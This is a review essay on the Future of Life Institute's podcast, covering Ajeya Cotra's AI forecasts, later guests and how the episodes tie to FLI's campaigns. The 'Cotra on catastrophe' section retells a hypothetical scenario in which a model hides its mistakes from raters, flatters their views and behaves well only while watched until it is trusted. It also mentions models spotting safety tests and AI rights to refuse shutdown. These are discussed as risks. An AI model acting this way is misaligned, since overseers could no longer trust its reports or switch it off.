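Docker's fourth guest was Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she defined transformative AI as AI that could speed up world economic growth tenfold, from the current 2–3 percent a year to 20–30 percent. The Industrial Revolution sped up growth by roughly the same factor. Her definition is based on what AI could do if companies sold it wherever it was profitable, so a system could meet it even if a government kept the system for military use and the growth never appeared.

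Cotra started with Laplace's rule of succession, a method that uses almost no information about AI. It estimates the chance of an event that has never happened by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n years without transformative AI, the chance that it arrives in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1). After 70 years of AI research, that gives 22 percent for the next 20 years and 50 percent for the next 70.

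Her own method, which she had published in 2020, is called biological anchors. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computing the human brain does. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith put it at about 10^15 simple calculations per second.
2. Assume that a human-level AI needs about as much, because evolution had strong reasons to make brains efficient.
3. Work out how much computing it would take to train a model of that size with current machine learning.
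4. Project when someone could afford it, given trends in hardware prices, software efficiency and spending.

The result was a 50 percent chance that enough computing would be affordable by 2050. In principle this is a late estimate, since researchers may find a cheaper method. Cotra still treated it as her median, because earlier forecasts of this kind had expected progress too soon.

By the interview she had moved the median to 2040. In 2020 she had assumed that a transformative system would have to learn new things as efficiently as people do. This ability is expensive to train, because the system finds out only much later whether it learned something useful. If feedback comes once an hour instead of once a second, training might cost 3,600 times as much. She now thought that a system could manage without this ability if it was good at programming, which offers plenty of examples and quick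 tests of whether code works. Such a system could speed up AI research, perhaps doing ten years of remaining work in one. She also expected early products to attract investment, which she had left out of her original trend lines.

Docker first objected that experts disagreed with Cotra. In a survey of about 700 machine-learning researchers, the median date for AI that outperforms people at every task was 2059. Cotra replied that the researchers hadn't thought about the question very hard, since they gave later dates for some individual tasks, such as automating mathematics, than for all tasks together. She also offered evidence that they were too cautious. In a 2021 contest, researchers and professional forecasters predicted when AI would score 50 percent on two difficult tests. Their median prediction was around 2026, but AI reached that score on both tests in 2022.

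He then asked about physical experiments and regulators, which could delay results by years. Cotra expected AI to transform lightly regulated areas first, such as software, trading and entertainment. She thought drug trials would stay slow, but AI would choose better drugs to test. When Docker asked whether developers would run out of training data, she said a shortage was one of the few things that could make her forecast wrong. But she said companies could pay experts to write new material, and a system could practise without limit on chess or mathematical proofs.

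Docker's last objection was that humans might have some creative ability that machines can't learn. He called this a risky question because people who had asked it before were later embarrassed. Cotra thought the first transformative systems would lack some human skills, probably including quick learning in unfamiliar situations. But she thought most growth comes from many small improvements rather than rare insights. AI has since proved famous conjectures in mathematics, so Docker was right to be wary.

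It is too early to judge the 2040 median, but Cotra's reason for moving it has held up well. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, though the economy is still far from growing at 20 percent a year. Cotra has since come to expect even more dramatic change. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, reports that she sees a meaningful chance of as much change in the next 23 years as in the last 10,000. He adds that she came third out of 413 in an AI forecasting contest.

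### Cotra on catastrophe

In the second Cotra interview, which the Future of Life Institute released a week later, Docker began by saying he had heard machine-learning researchers complain that people who worry about AI never describe a plausible disaster. Cotra had written a scenario in which a company called Magma trains a model called Alex, first to predict text and then to do many different tasks, with people rating the results. Alex learns from this variety to plan and solve problems in general. Magma works on ordinary safety problems, such as rude replies and deleted files, but does not take the possibility of an AI takeover seriously.

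The trouble comes from the ratings, because people reward what looks good to them, which is usually but not always what is good. Alex learns to hide mistakes if people lower its score when they discover one, and to express certain political views if people favour them. Cotra compared it to an English student who knows the professor's politics and writes the essay accordingly. Alex also understands that it is in training, so even if its goals differ from people's, it can behave well while they are watching, until companies and governments depend on it and it no longer has to.

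Docker objected that current models couldn't plan. Cotra said they already could to some extent, and predicted that this objection would start to look outdated within two to five years. Docker then described a model that gets 20 steps of a plan right but ruins it on the 21st. This was a stronger objection, because small error rates add up. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would complete 21 steps only about a third of the time, while one that is right 99 percent of the time would succeed about four times in five. Cotra agreed that usefulness might rise suddenly once errors became rare enough. But a model can also attempt a problem many times and choose the best answer. Google's Minerva, for example, did much better on school mathematics by generating 100 answers and taking the most common one.

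She was right about planning. Four years later, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The rest of the scenario is harder to assess. When Docker asked for real examples of deception, Cotra said that models already learned things their developers didn't intend, but that nobody had yet seen deception by a model that understood its own training. Such awareness has since become a problem for testers. Docker's December 2025 interview with Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, included a chapter called "Models Outsmart Safety Tests". This supports one part of Cotra's scenario, but a model's ability to recognise a test does not show that it would try to take over.

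### From interpretability to superintelligence

Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, appeared in three episodes in February 2023. He discussed mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what calculations a trained network performs. He argued that this could make AI safer because people could check how a model reaches its answers as well as whether the answers look right.

Docker asked Nanda whether models might resist interpretation, and whether understanding one network generalizes to others. They spent about ten minutes on whether interpretability research could keep up with AI progress. Keeping up is a serious problem for the approach, because a complete explanation of an old model is not much help with its successor. In the lightning round, Docker asked whether AI would replace mathematicians, whether relationships between people and AI are morally acceptable, and some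 twenty other questions.

Guests in 2025 talked less about how models work internally and more about who would control them. Tom Davidson, whose work on economic growth Cotra had recommended to Docker, discussed how a small group could use AI to seize power. Unlike the danger Cotra described, this one doesn't require an AI with goals of its own, and a perfectly obedient AI could make it worse if it obeys the wrong people.

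Ben Goertzel, who appeared on 23 May 2025 in an episode called "Facing Superintelligence", has spent much of his career trying to build AGI and favours going on to build superintelligence. His view conflicted with those of many of Docker's other guests, including Nate Soares of MIRI, who argued on the podcast four months later that building superintelligence would lead to human extinction.

In September 2025 the economist Basil Halperin discussed why interest rates might rise if markets expected transformative AI. People who expect to soon be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. He and Docker also discussed why AI did well on tests while its economic effects remained small.

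Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and head of policy at the AI Policy Network, discussed the same gap in the episode of 29 April 2026. The Future of Life Institute's episode notes describe his position as "neither a bubble nor a normal technology". In a bubble, investors would be paying for profits that never arrive, while a normal technology would change the economy gradually, as electricity did, and leave institutions time to adapt. Docker raised the slow adoption of AI by businesses and its effects on jobs and productivity, which are the best evidence that AI is a normal technology.

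They spent 15 minutes on Mythos, an Anthropic model, and what it meant for security. Cyber capabilities are a good test of Wildeford's case because attackers can use a new model immediately, even if ordinary companies adopt it slowly. But a technology can be an abnormal security threat and still spread through the rest of the economy at a normal pace. They also discussed when AI might overtake human forecasters, including Wildeford.

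### Other presenters

Javorsky, a physician and scientist, hosted two episodes in January 2023 with Sean Ekins, who uses AI to discover drugs. Ekins and his colleagues had taken a system that normally avoids toxic molecules and reversed it to look for them. It generated VX, an existing nerve agent. The first episode was about whether scientists should publish such findings, and the second was about regulation and how to keep dangerous chemical data safe.

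In March 2026 Javorsky appeared as a guest instead of an interviewer and told Docker that AI companies misunderstand what it takes to cure cancer. She argued that the main obstacles are the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives, and that more intelligence won't remove them. Cotra had told Docker in 2022 that better ideas would speed up drug discovery even if trials remained slow. If Javorsky is right, the gain would probably be smaller than Cotra expected.

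The podcast directory Blubrry lists a special episode that Labenz presented with the entrepreneur Flo Crivello about AI as a new form of life. The 2023 limited series *Imagine A World* was a separate project. Each part explored a version of 2045 in which humanity had avoided climate disaster, major wars and the worst harms of AI. FLI's earlier worldbuilding contest, which Perry covered in February 2022, was also set in 2045. FLI's listing of the series doesn't name a host.

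FLI still named Docker as host in August 2026. Four more episodes followed between 13 October and 13 November, with the journalist Garrison Lovely, the sociologist Sherry Turkle, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Max Tegmark. FLI lists them alongside its *What Happens When Insiders Sound the Alarm on AI?* (2025). It names the guests in that listing but not the interviewer, and has not announced a new host there.

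## How the episodes relate to the institute's campaigns

FLI lobbies governments, circulates open letters and pays for advertising, and all three hosts have worked for it. Its campaigns could therefore affect which subjects the podcast covers and which guests it invites. The range of subjects has narrowed. The table below shows the number of episodes on each subject in four periods. The counts come from the listings on Play Podcasts and, for 2026, from the front page of the podcast's site.

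| Period | Episodes | AI | Nuclear weapons | Climate or ozone | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 to October 2017 | 19 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 2021 | 17 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 2024 | 24 | 19 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Front page, June 2026 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two episodes from 2017 count under both AI and nuclear weapons. The nine "other" episodes of 2021 include two with the astronomer Avi Loeb about aliens and one about dangerous pathogens. In June 2026, engineered pandemics came up only as a danger that AI might increase.

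FLI's priorities have narrowed too. The feed's description still names climate change among the four risks FLI focuses on, but by December 2026 the institute listed only AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons as focus areas. Its home page had the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and an appeal about AI alone.

### Treaties and open letters

Conn timed several episodes to the negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The United Nations had voted in October 2016 to begin talks in March 2017. On 28 February Conn released an interview with Beatrice Fihn, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, and Susi Snyder of the Dutch peace organisation PAX. On 1 June she released a compilation of scientists, politicians and other citizens explaining why they supported a ban, including the Nobel laureate Martin Chalfie, the congresswoman Barbara Lee and FLI's president, Max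 Tegmark. In an episode four weeks later, two more campaigners discussed how a feared weapon comes to be banned. Countries adopted the treaty on 7 July.

These episodes presented the campaign's side. Perry's interview with Fihn, released on 22 January 2021, the day the treaty entered into force, was somewhat more balanced. According to the chapter times on Play Podcasts, the two spent about five minutes on the case for nuclear deterrence and another seven on arguments for and against smaller steps, such as giving up land-based missiles.

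Episodes related to FLI's campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack, also range from explanation to advocacy. In November 2016 Heather Roff and Peter Asaro explained to Conn what such weapons are and why their ethics are complicated. The April 2019 episode, "Why Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons", openly argued for a ban. Conn recorded it at a UN meeting where a ban was under discussion, and asked a physician, a lawyer and two human rights specialists for their strongest arguments. According to Play Podcasts, FLI added its own arguments and invited listeners to say which they found most compelling.

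In February 2021 Perry discussed the riskiest autonomous weapons with Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn, an expert on drone swarms. Emilia Javorsky of FLI introduced the subject, and the episode notes linked to a new website about it. The conversation covered verification and a narrower proposal to ban small weapons designed to attack people. Any ban would be very hard to verify because the same drone may be able to fly with or without a human choosing its targets. Perry returned to autonomous weapons that May with the computer scientist Bart Selman.

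The episodes are less closely linked to FLI's best-known letter. On 22 March 2023, FLI called on AI developers to pause for at least six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. In an interview released on 26 January, Docker had asked Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, whether the world could slow down AI development.

Eight days after the letter, Docker released the first of two interviews with Lennart Heim about compute, the computing power that AI systems need. The second, on 6 April, covered ways to monitor and restrict it. This is directly relevant to a pause, because training a very large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to monitor than software. Docker and Heim also discussed unintended consequences and other problems with the approach. Leahy returned on 13 and 20 April to talk about GPT-4, alignment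 research and how the public would react to more capable AI.

The notes for these interviews don't mention the letter. Given his weekly schedule, Docker may well have recorded the first Heim interview before the letter came out. The release of GPT-4 on 14 March would also explain much of the timing.

### FLI's essays, grants and prizes

Some episodes are about FLI's own publications. On 13 March 2025 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI and was then its executive director, discussed his essay *Keep the Future Human*. *Keep the Future Human* argues that humanity should "close the gates" on AGI and superintelligence before losing control of them, and proposes a four-step plan. FLI promoted the essay on its page of actions for the public and offered more than $100,000 in prizes for videos and other digital media that would bring the essay's ideas to more people.

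Aguirre, by then FLI's chief executive, returned in May 2026 with *A Better Path for AI*, a series of essays. He describes four races between AI companies: to capture people's attention, to win their emotional attachment, to automate their jobs and to build superintelligence. He thinks all four concentrate power and leave people with less control over their lives. He proposes building AI as tools for particular purposes instead, with legal liability for harm, limits on access and checks from outside the companies. The episode notes on the podcast platform Castbox include a link called "What You Can Do".

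The 98-minute episode with Aguirre had chapters on verification and on agents, the AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Agents are a hard case for his proposal. Companies pay for them because they don't wait for instructions at every step, but this also makes them harder to control.

Other episodes promoted particular FLI projects:

- In October 2021 Tegmark and FLI's grants team announced a $25 million programme for research on AI and existential safety.
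- In May 2024 Christian Nunes of the National Organization for Women joined Tegmark to discuss deepfakes, fake images or recordings of real people. The notes linked to the Ban Deepfakes campaign and to FLI's proposed amendments to legislation.
- In July 2024 Javorsky discussed how AI concentrates power, and invited applications for FLI grants on the subject.

FLI also gives an annual award to people whose services to the world it considers under-recognised. Matthew Meselson, who helped bring about the ban on biological weapons, talked to Conn and Tegmark in February 2019, the year he received it. Two later winners, Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen, told Perry in September 2021 how countries had phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These are good historical interviews, and they also describe precedents for what FLI wants governments to do about AI.

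Javorsky's March 2026 episodes on cancer relate to the institute's campaigns because technology executives often cite a cure for cancer as a reason to build superintelligence quickly. If she is right that data and incentives matter more than intelligence, building it more slowly would harm patients less than those executives suggest.

### Allies and colleagues

In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. Early in 2026 Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued on the podcast for a global ban. He compared AI regulation with tobacco regulation and discussed industry lobbying. The episode notes linked to ControlAI's job openings and its tools for contacting lawmakers. Miotti had already presented *A Narrow Path*, a plan for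 international control of AI, to Docker in October 2024.

FLI's own leaders appeared unusually often in late 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever* lists recent episodes with the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark on 27 October, Tegmark on 13 November, Leahy on 25 November and Aguirre on 2 December. All but Leahy co-founded FLI. Tegmark and Leahy both discussed swarms of AI agents. Tegmark warned about losing control, while Leahy discussed the swarms in connection with an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

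Aguirre's title makes his position on AI rights clear. An earlier guest, the philosopher Will MacAskill, approached the question differently. In late 2025 he discussed AI rights with Docker as part of a conversation about moral errors, and also considered making deals with misaligned AI. The disagreement depends partly on whether AI systems can have interests of their own. If they can, refusing them all rights could be a serious wrong. But rights to own property or to refuse to be switched off would make a dangerous system harder to stop, whether or not it had any experiences.

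### Children, family and AI companions

In 2026 the podcast spent much more time on chatbots that act as friends or partners, and on their effects on children, while FLI was making the same subject part of its largest public campaign.

| Date in 2026 | Campaign or podcast | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26–28 January | Campaign | Pro-Human AI Declaration drawn up in New Orleans |
| 9 February | Campaign | Launch of *Protect What's Human* |
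| February or March | Podcast | Zak Stein on AI and human attachment |
| March | Campaign | Public release of the declaration |
| May or June | Podcast | Michael Toscano on AI and the family |
| May or June | Podcast | Claire Boine on addictive AI companions |
| 22 October | Podcast | Sherry Turkle on "artificial intimacy" |

*Protect What's Human* is an advertising campaign for AI regulation. FLI could spend up to $8 million on it, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*).

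The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists principles for a broad coalition. Its preamble opposes a "race to replace" people as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", and says this race endangers childhood, family, faith and community. The organisations listed on its website include trade unions, Christian groups, the Institute for Family Studies and Miotti's ControlAI. In polling published by the institute, 83 percent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. The second most popular principle, with 77 percent, was that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI.

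The podcast guests expanded on these concerns. Stein, who studies child development and education, argued that an AI that behaves like a person can exploit the need for attachment that ties children to their parents. He also worried that people would lose mental skills by relying on AI. Toscano drew on Catholic social teaching and wanted governments to hold technology companies accountable to families. Boine, a legal scholar, discussed companion apps that are free at first but charge for extras, which gives companies a reason to make users attached before asking them to pay. She also described gaps in American and European law.

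The campaign's language also appears in the episodes. In May, FLI described Aguirre's essays as a way to steer AI away from "races to replace people", and in October it titled an interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely "The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us". Meanwhile, the campaign group Ekō was collecting signatures for the declaration under the title *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026). FLI also helped make a separate podcast, *ProHuman*, with the magazine Foreign Policy and The Elders, a group of former world leaders.

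Still, Docker was interested in the subject before the campaign began. He had discussed AI and deteriorating social skills with the activist Sneha Revanur in February 2024, and chatbots' effects on mental health with Steven Adler in December 2025. In April 2026 Carina Prunkl, a researcher on AI evaluation, also talked about companions. People outside FLI's coalition were interested in the subject too.

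### Advocacy or a changing field

A rough count of episodes linked to FLI's work can help separate the podcast's turn to AI from the influence of FLI's campaigns. It includes an episode if a guest was an FLI founder, employee, award winner or campaign ally, or if the subject was something FLI was campaigning about at the time. Nine of the first 19 episodes met either condition, as did 7 of 17 in 2021, 5 of 24 in 2024 and 7 of the 12 on the front page in June 2026. The last figure would be 4 of 12 without the interviews with Stein, Toscano and Boine.

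The links were therefore fewest in 2024, when about four-fifths of the episodes were about AI. If the campaigns had caused the turn to AI, links to them should have become more common as the share of AI episodes rose. The release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 explains the turn better. Of the eight episodes Docker had released by then, three were about nuclear weapons and one was about aliens. Two weeks later he discussed ChatGPT with the philosopher Anders Sandberg, and over the following years AI researchers, economists and politicians had far more to say about AI than before.

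However, FLI was part of that wider change, and its 2023 letter helped make AI risk a public issue. General interest in AI also doesn't explain why FLI's founders appeared so often in late 2026, or why the episode titles used the campaign's language.

Guests who disagree with FLI are better evidence of the podcast's independence. Besides Ben Goertzel, Docker interviewed Dan Faggella in May 2024 about whether humanity should eventually create AGI and what would make it a "worthy successor". The declaration later condemned an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, an idea close to one Docker explored in part of that interview. In January 2024 Flo Crivello and Nathan Labenz asked whether AI regulation would protect the large companies it was meant to control.

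Docker also raised objections with guests who shared FLI's aims. In a February 2024 interview about pausing AI, he and the activist Holly Elmore spent almost 19 minutes on the risks of a pause and on "hardware overhang", according to Play Podcasts. Hardware overhang is the concern that chips would keep improving during a pause, so developers could make a sudden leap when it ended. Docker and Elmore also discussed the possibility that China might not pause.

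Some episodes had no connection to a campaign. In 2024 Anousheh Ansari talked about prizes for innovation, and Nick Allardice about using AI to give cash to poor people. Annie Jacobsen gave a second-by-second account of a nuclear war, one of FLI's subjects, but did not promote any of its proposals.

The episodes on the June 2026 front page contained less disagreement. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock came closest to disagreeing, with a proposal that governments should prepare for advanced AI without fixing rules too early. One chapter of his interview covered whether this proposal was too convenient for the industry. None of the guests worked for a company developing advanced AI, although such companies are the main target of FLI's campaigns. Company staff may have refused invitations, but listeners heard the case against the companies more often than the companies' replies.

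### Editorial independence and criticism

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not appear to have published a policy on the podcast's editorial independence, and neither Docker nor his predecessors seem to have claimed any. FLI describes the series as "the FLI team in conversation" with researchers, policy experts and philosophers. It promises "nuanced discussions" on the front page, which commits it to quality but not to independence.

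FLI distinguished the host from the institute most clearly when it published Perry's 2021 conversation about non-dual awareness only as a special release. This suggests that a host had considerable freedom, but also that ordinary episodes represented FLI more closely.

FLI usually identifies its staff in the notes. It identified Mark Brakel, who discussed Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, as its director of policy, and Aguirre as its chief executive. An episode's connection to a campaign is less obvious when the guest is from outside FLI. The notes for Stein's and Toscano's interviews, for example, linked to the guests' own work but not to the declaration.

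Published criticism has addressed FLI as a whole. Dawn (2026) reported that prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House accused FLI of "AI doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China win the AI race. Aguirre's interview that May effectively replies to this, though he did not present it as a reply. He wanted companies to keep building useful AI tools, which partly answers the charge about innovation. His answer on China depends on international cooperation, and he would still need to show that rival governments would agree to it and could check each other's compliance.
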